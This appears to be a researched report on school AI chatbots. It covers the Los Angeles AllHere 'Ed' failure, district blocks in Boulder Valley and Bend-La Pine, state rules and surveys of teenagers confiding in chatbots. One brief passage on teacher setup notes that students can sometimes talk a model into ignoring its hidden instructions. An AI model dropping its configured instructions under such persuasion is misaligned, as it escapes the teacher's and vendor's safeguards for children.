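The board was preparing to dismiss Carvalho when he resigned. In a letter of 8 June, which Dale obtained for *Newly-released letters show LAUSD moved to fire Carvalho before he resigned*, the board president accused him of more than a dozen violations of district policy and, in some cases, state law. Two accusations involve AllHere. The board alleged that Carvalho accepted $4,633.37 in travel and lodging from the company to speak at a conference, and that he attended dinners during the procurement.

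Carvalho's lawyers called the letter a "political hit job". They said the outside-funded travel was public and often discussed with the district's lawyer, and that earlier district inquiries into AllHere had cleared him. The district later released an investigation report that, according to the lawyers, found no evidence that he had broken federal law in his dealings with AllHere or any other vendor. The board never voted on its accusations because he resigned first.

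Some commentary has gone further than the documents. Butcher and Smith (2026) cite reports that AllHere paid for trips to Denver and Washington and for tickets at Dodger Stadium. Their article, *AllHere Chatbot Scandal Shows How Not to Deploy AI*, was published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In Dale's account of the letter, LEGO's education division paid for the Denver trip, a telehealth company paid for the Washington trip, and a credit union paid for tickets to a Dodgers game.

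No court has decided whether Smith-Griffin defrauded anyone, whether AllHere mishandled student data, or whether anybody improperly steered the contract to the company.

### What the district could have checked

A buyer would normally start by checking the company's finances and earlier work. The district told LAist that it was "not made aware of any red flags" about AllHere's solvency, but that doesn't show whether it had asked. If prosecutors are right about the 2020 revenue, audited accounts for that year should have led any buyer to ask more questions before giving AllHere a $6.2 million project. Figures supplied by Smith-Griffin might not have helped, since she allegedly misled professional investors for more than three years.

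AllHere's earlier work was easier to judge. Rick Gay, who runs business services for a Texas school district, told Education Week that buyers should ask for references from districts with similar projects and a demonstration of similar tools. AllHere would probably have struggled to offer either because, according to Whiteley, it had never built anything like Ed. Outside praise was a poor substitute for these checks, since *Time* magazine ranked AllHere among the world's top education technology companies in April 2024, two months before it collapsed.

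The district ran a pilot with about 1,000 students before the launch. It has published no results, so outsiders cannot tell what the pilot measured or whether a bad result would have delayed the launch. The public launch came less than nine months after the contract began. For comparison, Ashok Goel at Georgia Tech began developing Jill Watson, a chatbot for adult learners, in 2016, and eight years later his team had used it in only 60 or 70 of the university's roughly 3,000 classes. A longer pilot might have shown that few families wanted Ed or that it gave wrong answers, but it would not have revealed the state of AllHere's finances. Students and parents also could not have seen what the software was adding to their prompts.

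Security testing could have exposed that problem. The district says that it reviewed Ed closely, but no record of a technical test is public, and the review may have involved only reading the company's documents. An engineer with access to the system could have typed "Hello" into a test account, read the full prompt that left AllHere's software, and noted which companies and countries received it. If Whiteley is right, this would have taken an afternoon. The same test would have checked data location, which the contract covered but which the district has shown no sign of verifying. The district could also have run the test when Whiteley's emails arrived.

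Payment is harder to judge because the district had not released the invoices by March 2026 and no payment schedule is public. AllHere collected about half the value of a five-year contract in roughly its first year, according to the district's statement to the Los Angeles Times (2024). This may be fair, since much of the work on new software comes at the start, and school officials have reportedly said that the district received what it paid for. If each payment had depended on a milestone, such as a passed security test or a set number of schools using Ed every week, the district would have had to check the project's progress before paying. The district did stop payment on a pending invoice at the end.

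The Miami-Dade school district, which Carvalho ran before he moved to Los Angeles, bought a messaging service from AllHere in October 2022, after he had left. Government Technology's *AI Company Collected $1.6M from Miami-Dade Schools Before Bankruptcy* reports that the district had paid about $1.6 million of a $1.8 million contract when the company failed. Miami-Dade's contract was smaller than the one in Los Angeles, but it lost a larger share of the money.

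Los Angeles Unified kept the rights to the chatbot, and AllHere worked as a consultant. After AllHere collapsed, Los Angeles Unified insisted that Ed "belongs" to the district and that district privacy rules would still protect the data whatever happened to the company. But the district could not run the chatbot without AllHere's staff. Other parts of Ed stayed online, and the district said the chatbot would return once people could supervise it again. In 2026, Keierleber and Moore could not establish what had become of the chatbot. Legal ownership of the data also helps less if other companies had logged copies, as Whiteley alleged.

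There is no public sign that the district had a plan for AllHere's insolvency. Such a plan might require the company to warn the district early of financial trouble, leave a working copy of the code with a third party, and certify that it and its suppliers have deleted student data. The district said the collapse surprised it and that several businesses were interested in buying AllHere. The company went into Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells whatever is left to pay creditors. Its biggest asset was the Los Angeles contract, valued at $2.88 million in court records that the Miami Herald examined.

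Miami-Dade was no better prepared for AllHere's collapse. It learned by email on 18 June 2024 that the company had furloughed its entire staff, and it blocked the company three days later. An administrator told a hearing that the service had more than 3,000 users and that the district had no way to contact them. Miami-Dade then moved to bar AllHere from its contracts for three years, although the company had ceased to exist.

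Jeremy Roschelle of Digital Promise, a non-profit that works on school technology, estimated in 2024 that only about a third of start-ups selling AI products to schools would survive another year. If he is right, a district that buys from one will probably need the exit plan.

### AI or ordinary purchasing?

Specialists who have drawn lessons from the case largely agree that a district should decide what problem it wants to solve before it looks for a product, try the product on a small group, and write data terms into the contract with penalties for misuse. Punya Mishra of Arizona State University warned districts not to rely on a vendor's privacy policy, because companies change hands and terms disappear. *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) reports that after Carvalho's resignation, Rachel White of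 the University of Texas at Austin advised districts to involve several people in vetting and to distrust a recommendation even from someone they know.

Goel and Bree Dusseault of the Center for Reinventing Public Education differ over how much of the trouble came from AI. Goel thought that leaders had believed the hype about what AI could do for learning. He added that a bigger company would have cost more and carried less risk, and that many districts weigh costs and benefits but neglect risk. Dusseault put more weight on how new the market was. AllHere was on lists of recommended companies, which she took as a sign that no standard of quality yet existed for AI vendors. She thought even a conscientious buyer in 2023 would have struggled to tell a capable company from an incapable one.

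Others see a familiar failure of public contracting. Stephen Aguilar of the University of Southern California acknowledged that start-ups feel pressure to overpromise, but he held the district responsible. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of outsourcing, includes AllHere's contract in the $10 billion of outside contracts that the district had approved since Carvalho arrived in 2022. Butcher and Smith blame both graft and an untested teaching fad. Their main remedy, letting families leave for other schools when officials uncover fraud, would not help a district inspect a vendor's software.

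The district's history supports the view that Ed was a purchasing failure. In 2013, under different leadership, the district announced plans to give every student an iPad, a project that involved no chatbot. Few classrooms adopted the iPads, teachers had too little training, and the FBI investigated how the district had awarded the contracts, though it closed the case without charges. AllHere's insolvency would have done similar damage if the company had been selling timetabling software, as Miami-Dade found with AllHere's messaging service.

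Since then the board has voted to cap screen time, and in September 2026 the district blocked students' use of generative AI. Neither measure changes how the district checks a supplier's finances or tests its product. AI seems to have made the alleged data problem worse. An ordinary attendance service has no reason to send a child's grades abroad in response to a parent's greeting, but a chatbot that gives personal answers needs access to many kinds of records and may pass them to another company's model.

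## District rules in Boulder Valley and Bend-La Pine, and the state rules behind them

Los Angeles commissioned its own chatbot, but two smaller districts, Boulder Valley in Colorado and Bend-La Pine in Oregon, bought MagicSchool. In early 2026, both had to respond to chatbot changes. Boulder Valley blocked ChatGPT after seeing that OpenAI was adding features to it. Bend-La Pine missed an announcement that MagicSchool had withdrawn a chatbot character from students, and the district's technology director was still defending the character two weeks later.

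### Boulder Valley blocks ChatGPT

On 11 February 2026 Boulder Valley's IT department announced that it was blocking ChatGPT. In an email quoted in *The BVSD ChatGPT Ban*, an article in the student newspaper CHS Warrior Scroll, the department blamed "big changes" to the platform. The block applies to students using school devices and school Wi-Fi.

One change let up to 20 people share a group chat and tell ChatGPT how to behave in it. Lynn Gershman, the district's academic services director, said that if students bullied each other there, "we can't see it or manage it" (GovTech's *Boulder Valley Schools, Colo., Ban ChatGPT for Students*). The other was a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual content for users who proved they were 18. ChatGPT checked age with a selfie video or a photo of an identity document, and Gershman thought students could easily get around both checks.

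The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed adult mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in late March. The company said it first wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). The Brazilian newspaper A Crítica wrote in September that the feature still had no launch date. Boulder Valley therefore acted partly because of a feature that OpenAI has not released. This was still reasonable, because a district that waits for the release may hear about it first from its students, and the group chats were reason enough to act.

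The group chats show how a vendor's update can undo an earlier judgement about safety. A district assessing a chatbot that students use individually worries mainly about what it will answer. Once the company adds group chats, the same account also lets students message each other, with the risks of bullying that any messaging service has, even though the district has signed and installed nothing new. Boulder Valley caught the change because, Gershman told CBS, staff had been watching for OpenAI to add chat rooms (CBS News' *This Colorado school district just banned ChatGPT. Here's what they're doing instead*).

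Boulder Valley had tolerated ChatGPT without formally approving it before blocking it. Axios' *BVSD blocks ChatGPT over new safety concerns* reports that the district had taken a "hands-off approach" to AI and meant to block a chatbot only when a decision by its maker put students' safety in doubt. Denver's schools had blocked ChatGPT a month earlier over the same two features. Denver's deputy superintendent told Chalkbeat that his district had never explicitly approved ChatGPT for its 89,000 students. It kept Gemini, which he said worked better with its monitoring system and privacy rules (Chalkbeat's *Denver schools blocking students’ access to ChatGPT over concerns about group chats* (2026)).

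Boulder Valley's block had a large gap because students could still open Claude, Perplexity or Gemini on the school network. They could log in only with a personal email address, since the district had blocked logins from their school Google accounts. A student who switched from ChatGPT to one of these tools was no better protected, because the district has no contract covering personal accounts and cannot read their chats. Blocking websites also does little about AI features inside software that schools already use. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) raises the same difficulty about the later city-wide suspensions.

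The district kept MagicSchool, which it had bought in early 2024, because students can use it only when a teacher sets it up for them. OpenAI responded to the block by pointing to a free version of ChatGPT with stronger privacy terms, but that version is for teachers, so it did not address a complaint about students. The student newspaper found that more than 2,500 teachers in the district had tried MagicSchool by March 2025, but few kept using it.

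Boulder Valley did all this without an AI policy. A committee of about 50 teachers, parents and students that meets monthly generally supported the block. When the school board discussed AI on 24 March, its vice president said any concrete policy was at least two years away.

### Raina in Bend-La Pine

Bend-La Pine adopted an AI policy in 2025 that left teachers broad freedom to decide what was appropriate for students. The district already blocked ChatGPT and Gemini on student iPads, but the problem arose in the product it had approved.

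MagicSchool's chatbot had a persona called Raina, with rainbow hair and a unicorn beanie. Baires (2026), in *Bend parents protested an AI chatbot* for Oregon Public Broadcasting, reported that the company's promotional videos presented Raina as a "new best friend" for teachers and students. The district brought Raina into classrooms early in 2026, for students whose teachers turned it on. On 28 January, MagicSchool removed Raina from the student side of its product everywhere but left it available to teachers.

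Thirteen days later, parents filled a school board meeting to protest. They brought a letter with more than 1,100 signatures, which they had collected in about three weeks. In it, they asked the board to cut screen time and reconsider the district's growing reliance on iPads, educational apps and generative AI, including chatbots, according to the local newspaper Bend Source. But the protest focused mainly on Raina. Natalie Houston, a counsellor who helped lead it, said that children readily believe in things that aren't real, especially humanlike ones.

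Neither the parents nor the district's technology leaders knew that MagicSchool had removed Raina. Scott McDonald, the IT director, told Baires that students could use it when a teacher enabled it, and he defended the district's approach as intentional and slow. He learned of the removal from her reporting, and later confirmed that MagicSchool had announced it in a January newsletter to district officials. The company's spokesperson called the parents' concerns about chatbots and unhealthy relationships "valid" and said they were the reason it had removed Raina.

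The change that the district missed made the product safer, but the district might also have missed a riskier feature if MagicSchool had announced one in the same newsletter. Lawyers advise districts to make vendors give notice of changes. Bend-La Pine did get notice, but apparently nobody there was responsible for reading it and deciding whether teachers and parents needed to know. Houston and another parent, Annelise Cappy, said the episode undermined the district's claim to have vetted its products well. That criticism seems fair about Raina, although the district was stricter than many about general-purpose chatbots.

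The episode also shows how much influence one vendor can have. Bend-La Pine pays roughly $64,000 a year for MagicSchool, about $4 per student, and a customer of that size has little say over the design. Two weeks before the withdrawal, MagicSchool's chief executive told Congress that the company served more than 7 million educators (Khan (2026), in *Written Testimony of Adeel Khan*). MagicSchool would not tell Baires how many other districts had let students talk to Raina.

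On 14 April the school board passed a resolution requiring the district to review all its classroom technology, set standards for each grade level and remove products that lack evidence. Bend Source's *Bend-La Pine Schools Creates Policy to Review Tech in Classrooms* describes delighted parents and one dissenting board member, Cameron Fischer, who doubted that the district had the means to carry it out. The resolution may not change much for MagicSchool. Karen Rush, the district's educational technology director, said she was confident that everything in use already met the evidence standard, and that staff would check again every year. By Baires's dates, Raina was added and removed within about a month, so a yearly check could have missed it. The district still uses MagicSchool outside its youngest classes, and about 20% of its students have tried it.

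### What a teacher can configure

Both districts defended MagicSchool by saying that teachers control it. A teacher creates an online room, chooses from more than 40 tools for students, and shares a link (Educators Technology's *MagicSchool AI Review* (2026)). The teacher can then add their own instructions to the vendor's hidden ones.

Stephen Kelly, who teaches anatomy at a Boulder Valley high school, spent part of a summer "training" a MagicSchool chatbot to answer as he would. This almost certainly meant writing instructions and adding course material, because a teacher cannot alter the language model itself. Kelly calls the chatbot "an always-on version of me", and it takes students through a problem step by step without giving them the answer. Gabrielle Fuqua, a middle school teacher in the same district, gave her chatbot the academic standards and her class materials so that it could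 explain what a student had missed while absent.

Hidden instructions like these reduce the risk that a chatbot does the student's work or contradicts the lesson. They are less reliable as a safety measure, because a persistent student can sometimes persuade the model to ignore them and because teachers write them for the situations they expect. A teacher setting up a chatbot about the digestive system may not think of a student who tells it that she has stopped eating, so the vendor's own instructions have to cover that case.

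**Topic limits** keep the conversation on the lesson and make unsuitable content less likely. They are hard to set well because anatomy students have good reasons to ask about sex, alcohol and overdoses. A strict limit can also make the chatbot return to the math lesson when a child says she is unhappy. McDonald said teachers in Bend-La Pine could assign a chatbot that doesn't use the live internet and answers from content curated by MagicSchool. That keeps new web pages out of the answers, but a language model still writes each reply and can get things wrong.

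Chatbot personas are used for teaching or for appeal, and they add a safety risk. Kelly sets up a chatbot that plays a patient so that students can work through a medical case. This persona has a clear purpose and disappears when the lesson ends. MagicSchool's earlier assistant, Raina, was a permanent character that helped with everything, and a child could easily have come to think of it as a friend. MagicSchool has replaced Raina with a neutral "AI Learning Assistant" but still offers character chatbots. In *Student companionship and responsible AI in schools*, O'Keefe, a product manager at MagicSchool, explains that teachers must now confirm a character's teaching purpose before assigning it, and that students first see a message saying it is a simulation. A busy teacher may click through the confirmation without thinking about it. The message appears at the start of a chat, but O'Keefe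 says the concern about companionship usually builds up over many conversations.

Filters have the same weakness. They can catch a threat or a sexual remark because the words are alarming, but a child who chats with an AI tutor every night for company may never type anything that triggers them. MagicSchool says it uses automated evaluations and human reviewers to look for "boundary drift", a chatbot's shift from tutoring into something more personal. O'Keefe gives no figures for how often these checks find it.

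MagicSchool gives teachers a view of student activity that ChatGPT's group chats lacked. Teachers can watch participation as it happens, see how much each student uses a tool, and get automatic summaries of progress. Students who know that a teacher can read their chats are probably less likely to misuse the chatbot. But a teacher with five classes of 30 has 150 students' chats to read, some of them from late at night, and a summary of progress in anatomy could easily leave out the one sentence the teacher needed to see.

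Boulder Valley therefore had good reason to prefer MagicSchool, if teachers read the chats. Neither district has published figures on how often teachers do.

### What states require of districts

Oregon left Bend-La Pine to work out most of this for itself. In 2023 it became the first state to publish guidance on generative AI in schools, but the guidance does not bind districts, and the state does not track which tools they adopt. The guidance encourages use and says all students should have access to generative AI tools so they can learn to use them well.

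Ohio has gone further, with a 2025 law that required every district to adopt a policy by 1 July 2026 (Counsel Stack's *Artificial intelligence policy* (2025)). The law doesn't specify what the policy must contain or set a penalty for not having one. The law firm KJK warns that adopting the state's model policy makes a district compliant but doesn't by itself make it safe (KJK's *Ohio's July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026)). In September, districts around Columbus were each applying the requirement in their own way (Haq's *How are central Ohio school districts implementing the state's AI policy requirement* (2026)).

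Ohio's model policy, the Department of Education and Workforce's *AI in Education* (2025), forbids any assignment that requires a tool the district cannot provide. This would prevent the common problem of teachers making homework depend on students' own ChatGPT accounts. The policy also bans unapproved tools and tells users to respect age limits. But it does not mention personas, companionship, or how a chatbot should treat a distressed child, so a district could have adopted it in full and still given students Raina. The two western districts also cast doubt on how much a requirement to have a policy can achieve by itself, since Boulder Valley acted in time without one and Bend-La Pine missed the change despite having one.

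Florida's rule is much more specific. The state's Board of Education approved it on 16 September 2026 (WLRN's *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges* (2026)), after the legislature failed to pass a bill on AI companies that included parental controls over children's chatbot use (Tallahassee Reports' *New Requirement for Schools*). Districts and charter schools have until 1 July 2027 to add the rule to their internet safety policies.

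The text put to the board, Florida Department of Education's *6A-1.0957 Internet Safety Policy*, reverses the usual arrangement in which the school consents for the family. Before a student uses an AI tool directly, a parent must opt in, and the school must offer a comparable alternative without AI to those who don't. Districts must also

- publish a list of approved tools and review more closely any tool meant for fifth grade or below;
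- make sure that tools keep records of student interactions for at least 30 days, so that parents can see them;
- report to the state which tools they use, how often and for how long;
- bar vendors from using student data to train commercial AI models.

A separate clause bars districts from deploying AI that is "designed, marketed, or configured" to simulate friendship or to meet a student's social or emotional needs. It also prohibits humanlike features meant to keep a student talking. MagicSchool marketed Raina with "best friend" videos, which alone would probably have disqualified it. Kelly's patient should pass, because its humanlike features serve a lesson. A harder case is a tutor whose vendor has instructed it to comfort an upset child before sending her to a counsellor. That instruction arguably configures the tutor to meet an emotional need, so a cautious vendor might make it colder.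 It would be better if the state said explicitly that a kind reply and a referral are allowed.

The Florida rule also has gaps. It covers only tools that a school makes available for educational purposes, so the opt-in would not apply to a chatbot that students find on the open web. Vendors must disclose known limitations in how their tools teach, but districts may approve a tool that nobody has independently studied. None of the new AI provisions requires a district to review a tool again, or ask parents again, when the vendor adds a feature, so Boulder Valley's problem could arise in Florida with an approved product.

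Other states mostly advise districts. Illinois, as described earlier, leaves the decisions to them. Montana's School Boards Association, a membership body, issued a template in autumn 2025. The following June, districts in Missoula, Florence and Stevensville were still considering how much of it to adopt (GovTech's *Montana School Boards Gradually Adopt AI Guidelines* (2026)). A Maryland state senator called school AI policies there "all over the map" in States Newsroom's *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble* (2026). More laws are coming. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker 2026 State AI in Education Bills* (2026) lists 71 bills on AI in classroom teaching across 27 states, and Pluribus News reports that states enacted more than a dozen laws on AI in schools during the year.

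The federal government has mainly promoted AI in schools. President Trump issued an executive order on AI literacy early in his second term. In a July 2025 letter, the Department of Education told schools that they could spend existing federal grants on AI, including tutoring, if they followed the grants' rules. In April 2026, the department made AI literacy and ethical use a priority for some grants, according to the blog Smart AI Trends. A grant priority influences which projects get money, but does not require a district that already has a chatbot to test or supervise it.

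### Do companion chatbot laws reach a school tutor?

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, regulates companion chatbots wherever people use them. Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine, follow a protocol when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and report to the state every year. People can also sue for damages (Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025)). If the law covered a school's AI tutor, families could sue under it, a right FERPA does not give them.

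The law defines companion chatbots more broadly than the name suggests. The definition covers a chatbot that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by having humanlike features and being able to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. Whether a chatbot qualifies depends on what it can do. Its purpose matters only for the listed exemptions, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *California Companion Chatbot Bill*, so a vendor could not avoid the law simply by calling its product a tutor. Crowell & Moring thinks the definition could cover ordinary website assistants (*California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*).

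The exemptions cover customer service, business operations, some video game characters and some voice-controlled devices, but none mentions education. A vendor might rely on the exemption for bots used only for "productivity and analysis related to source information", which AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* sets out in full. Essay feedback arguably fits that description, but it becomes hard to argue that people use the bot *only* for such things once a student starts telling it about her parents' divorce.

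Raina would have been at serious risk of falling under California's law because it was a named character that its maker promoted as a friend. A general-purpose chatbot that remembers earlier conversations would also be at serious risk, even under a school licence. A plain tutor that has no persona and starts afresh each time probably falls outside the law because it can hardly sustain a relationship. Kelly's patient probably does too because, although humanlike, it lasts for only one lesson. New York's law looks narrower because it refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history or start conversations unprompted, which California's does not (Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*).

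It is also unclear who would be responsible. An operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California. That definition clearly covers a vendor and might cover a district that gives out accounts, although the drafters were probably thinking of companies.

Even where SB 243 applies, it allows companion chatbots if the operator meets its requirements, so a California school could still have offered Raina on those terms, but a Florida district could not. The teachers' unions' contract with Microsoft and Anthropic takes Florida's approach. MagicSchool withdrew Raina four weeks after SB 243 took effect. The company attributes the change to parents' concerns and "emerging standards" and does not mention the law, but a neutral assistant is also much easier to defend under SB 243.

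## Surveys of students' emotional and personal use

Florida banned school chatbots that simulate friendship, and MagicSchool withdrew Raina, both out of concern that students would confide in software. Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths have made that concern more urgent. Surveys leave little doubt that many teenagers confide in chatbots, but they are much less useful for determining whether a district's students confide in the chatbot it bought.

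*Hand in Hand* (2025), by Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), came closest to an answer. CDT is an American non-profit that campaigns for civil rights in technology. Between June and August 2025, it ran online surveys of 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12, and of 806 teachers and 1,018 parents of students in grades 6 to 12, using quotas and weighting to match each group nationally. The findings on emotional use come from the high school students, so they do not cover younger children, though nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

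CDT asked students whether "they or a friend of theirs" had held back-and-forth conversations with AI for various purposes during the 2024–25 school year. It found that

- 43% said yes for advice on relationships with friends, family or partners;
- 42% said yes for mental health support of the kind a school counsellor might give;
- 42% said yes for a friend or companion;
- 42% said yes for escape from real life, such as pretending to be in a fantasy world;
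- 19% said yes for a romantic relationship.

The three 42% figures come from separate questions. Schoolwork was still more common, with 64% reporting tutoring or feedback on a subject.

### What "or a friend" does to a percentage

The questions cover students' friends as well as the students themselves, so none of these figures is the share of students who use AI in the way described. A student who has never told a chatbot anything personal should answer yes if one friend has. The wording also became looser as the findings spread. The headline of an NPR story, Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship*, continues "or knows someone who has". The headline would be wrong without those words, but they are broader than the survey's wording because teenagers know many more people than they would call friends.

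Counting friends' use can push a survey figure well above the share of students who use a chatbot themselves. Suppose that 12% of students use one for emotional support, that each student knows the habits of three friends, and that friends are no more alike than strangers. The chance that neither the student nor any of the three friends does so is 0.88⁴, or about 60%. About 40% of students would therefore answer yes, close to CDT's 42%. Under the same assumptions, if 5% of students used a chatbot for romance, about 19% would answer yes.

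The assumptions ignore the fact that friends resemble each other. If one member of a group confides in a chatbot, the others are more likely to do so, which would put the true rate above 12%. The rate would also be higher if students keep such conversations from their friends, as many probably do, and lower if students have large circles of friends. CDT's figures therefore fit a wide range of true rates, and they are better evidence that emotional use is familiar to teenagers than of how many teenagers do it.

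### Surveys that ask students about themselves

Researchers who ask teenagers only about their own use get lower figures. In Pew Research Center data, 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used AI for emotional support (Jungco, 2026, *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows*), and 16% said they had used it for casual conversation (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media, also got 12% for emotional or mental health support in a survey about AI companions (California School Boards Association, *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*).

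Common Sense Media's next survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), produced a much higher number. The polling firm SSRS questioned 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who use AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly 32% of all the children surveyed. A quarter of the children who had done this said they sometimes feel that AI understands them better than most people do.

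The wording probably explains much of the gap between 12% and 32%. A child who asks ChatGPT how to apologise to a friend has discussed a personal problem, but might not call it emotional support. HealthDay's *13 percent of U.S. teens, young adults use generative AI* (2025) describes a survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21, of whom 13.1% had asked AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. The rate was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21, so it must have been well below 13% among those under 18. Use is also growing. The medical news site AJMC (2026) reports that 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults sought mental health advice from chatbots in 2025, up from 13.1% the year before.

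The largest study comes from Canada. Between May 2025 and March 2026, 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 filled in anonymous surveys at schools run by four Ontario school boards. According to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*, 8,408 of them (about 21%) had used a chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships. Four boards do not represent Canada, but the sample is nearly forty times the size of CDT's and includes children as young as nine.

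The survey setting may also affect what students report. SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) explains that the firm reached children through their parents, who belong to its survey panel. A child who suspects that a parent will see the answers may leave out the most personal ones. An anonymous survey at school removes some of that pressure, though students may still hold back if a classmate sitting nearby could see their answers.

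| Survey | Who answered | Use reported | Result | School supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laird and colleagues | 1,030 US students, grades 9–12 | Mental health support, by the student or a friend | 42% | One question on school devices, tools and software together |
| University of Ottawa | 39,761 Ontario students, grades 4–12 | Own use for feelings or relationship advice | 21% | No figure given |
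| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,204 US children aged 9–17 | Own use to discuss feelings or personal problems | 37% of AI users | Question on school or personal device |
| Pew, in Jungco | US teenagers aged 13–17 | Own use for emotional support | 12% | Figure is for AI in general |

Reported use in England is unusually low. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that nearly 3% of surveyed adolescents there had turned to chatbots for mental health support, with markedly higher use among marginalised and vulnerable young people. Some of the difference from America may be real, but some may come from the narrow phrase "mental health support", since a teenager who asks a chatbot about a quarrel at home may not think of it as mental health.

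All these figures depend on what young people remember and are willing to admit, and most count a child who confided once the same as a child who confides every night. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) examines how many young Americans use AI apps and how much time they spend in them. Time data can't show what they talked about, which would require records of the actual conversations. But if a small minority accounts for most of the heavy use, a school's concern about emotional dependence applies mostly to that minority.

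### The 31% and the difference between a device and a tool

Laird and colleagues also found that 31% of students who have personal conversations with AI, meaning conversations about anything other than schoolwork, do so using "a device, tool, or software provided by their school".

This figure covers both a student who uses a tutoring chatbot in a MagicSchool room that her teacher set up and a student who opens his own ChatGPT account on a school laptop. Only the first is using a chatbot that the school chose. CDT did not publish how many students were in each group.

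Gallup found in early 2026 that 28% of students get AI tools from their school, while 49% can open them on a school computer. If all of CDT's 31% used school-provided chatbots, nearly every student with such a chatbot would have to have used it for personal conversation, unless students who hold personal conversations were much more likely than others to have one. It seems more likely that a large part of the 31% used their own accounts on school laptops. The comparison is loose because the two surveys were months apart and asked different questions.

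Students may also have misjudged what their school provides. Someone who uses Gemini through a school Google account could easily think of it as Google's product and answer no, which would make the 31% too low.

Multiplying the 42% by the 31% does not give the share of high school students who get mental health support from AI through their school, because the 42% includes friends' use and the 31% covers every kind of personal conversation, including requests for song lyrics and football scores. Laird and colleagues also don't state how many students the 31% is based on. It may be the 676 who said they had held back-and-forth conversations with AI, in which case the 31% represents about 210 people.

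A school may learn about a student's problem through a chatbot it did not choose, because students can use their own chatbots on school laptops. In the same survey, 87% of students said their school monitors what students do online. Laird told NPR that students with their own computers can in effect keep their messages private, while those who rely on school devices cannot. A teenager from a poorer family may therefore confide in ChatGPT on a laptop the school monitors.

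### Heavier school use and more emotional use

The finding in *Hand in Hand* most relevant to schools is a correlation between the number of ways AI is used in class and students' emotional and personal use of it. CDT divided students into three groups of similar size by how many ways they said AI was used in their classes. In the group that reported no uses or one, 9% said that they or a friend had had a romantic relationship with AI, compared with 16% in the group that reported two or three uses and 32% in the group that reported four to six. The shares for companionship, mental health support and escape rose from 23–27% in the lowest group to 59–63% in the highest.

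Schools could have caused these large differences in several ways. Using chatbots in class every day makes talking to one feel normal, and a school account gives a student access that a parent might have refused. Students might also turn to AI because they feel more distant from their teachers. In the highest group, 56% of students said that using AI in class makes them feel less connected to their teacher, compared with 46% in the lowest. That ten-point gap is far too small to account for the other differences.

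According to Michigan Public, Laird says the surveys showed some strong correlations, which is accurate. Students who report a lot of classroom AI are more likely to report emotional use around them, but a district cannot tell from this whether emotional use would fall if teachers used less AI, because several other explanations would produce the same numbers.

One problem is that the same students supplied both answers, and CDT did not check with schools how much AI they used. A student who is keen on AI will notice it in class, remember more examples, and probably have friends who are keen on it too, so two students in the same classroom could end up in different groups.

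Other results in the report make this explanation more plausible. Among students who reported many classroom uses, 61% had heard of a deepfake, a realistic fake image or recording, of someone connected with their school, compared with 16% of those who reported few or none. An AI tutor or grading program seems unlikely to lead classmates to make fake videos of each other. More likely, some students are more aware of everything to do with AI, or more inclined to tick yes, and they would report more companionship and romance for the same reason.

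The measure of school use is also a poor guide to how much students talk to chatbots in class. The classroom uses CDT listed for teachers include grading and writing curriculum material, so a student who counts uses like these could report that their school uses AI heavily without ever having been given a chatbot.

Students' circumstances could also affect both answers. Students with a formal plan for a disability were more likely than others to have back-and-forth conversations with AI (73% against 63%) and to have them every week (50% against 30%). If schools also use more AI with these students, school use and these conversations would rise together even if neither caused the other. Family income is a weaker explanation. Parents earning $100,000 or more were more likely than those earning under $50,000 to say that their child had used AI (81% against 58%), but Gallup found that students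 from lower-income homes are more likely to get AI tools from school.

The Ontario study avoids some of these problems because it asked students only about their own use of AI, both for schoolwork and for emotional reasons. Those who used AI a lot for schoolwork were again more likely to use it for emotional reasons, so CDT's wording alone does not explain the link. But Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids* describes the increase as slight, while CDT's figures show doubling and tripling.

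Using AI for schoolwork is also different from using AI that the school supplied. Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026), a survey of 1,017 teenagers in April and May of that year, found that 68% of those who use AI for schoolwork use general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, and only 14% use tutors such as Khanmigo. A student can ask ChatGPT for help with chemistry and then discuss a break-up in the same conversation. Homework may well be how many teenagers start talking to chatbots about personal matters, and this could happen in a school that has never bought one.

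### Distress and chatbot use

Schools would want to know whether confiding in a chatbot harms students, even if they had no part in it. In the Ontario study, serious emotional problems were about twice as common among students who used AI for emotional support, with 57.7% meeting the threshold compared with 29.2% of other students. After the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, students' sense that they matter to others, and use of AI for schoolwork, the problems were only 26% more common. Much of the original gap therefore reflected existing differences between students who use chatbots this way and those who don't.

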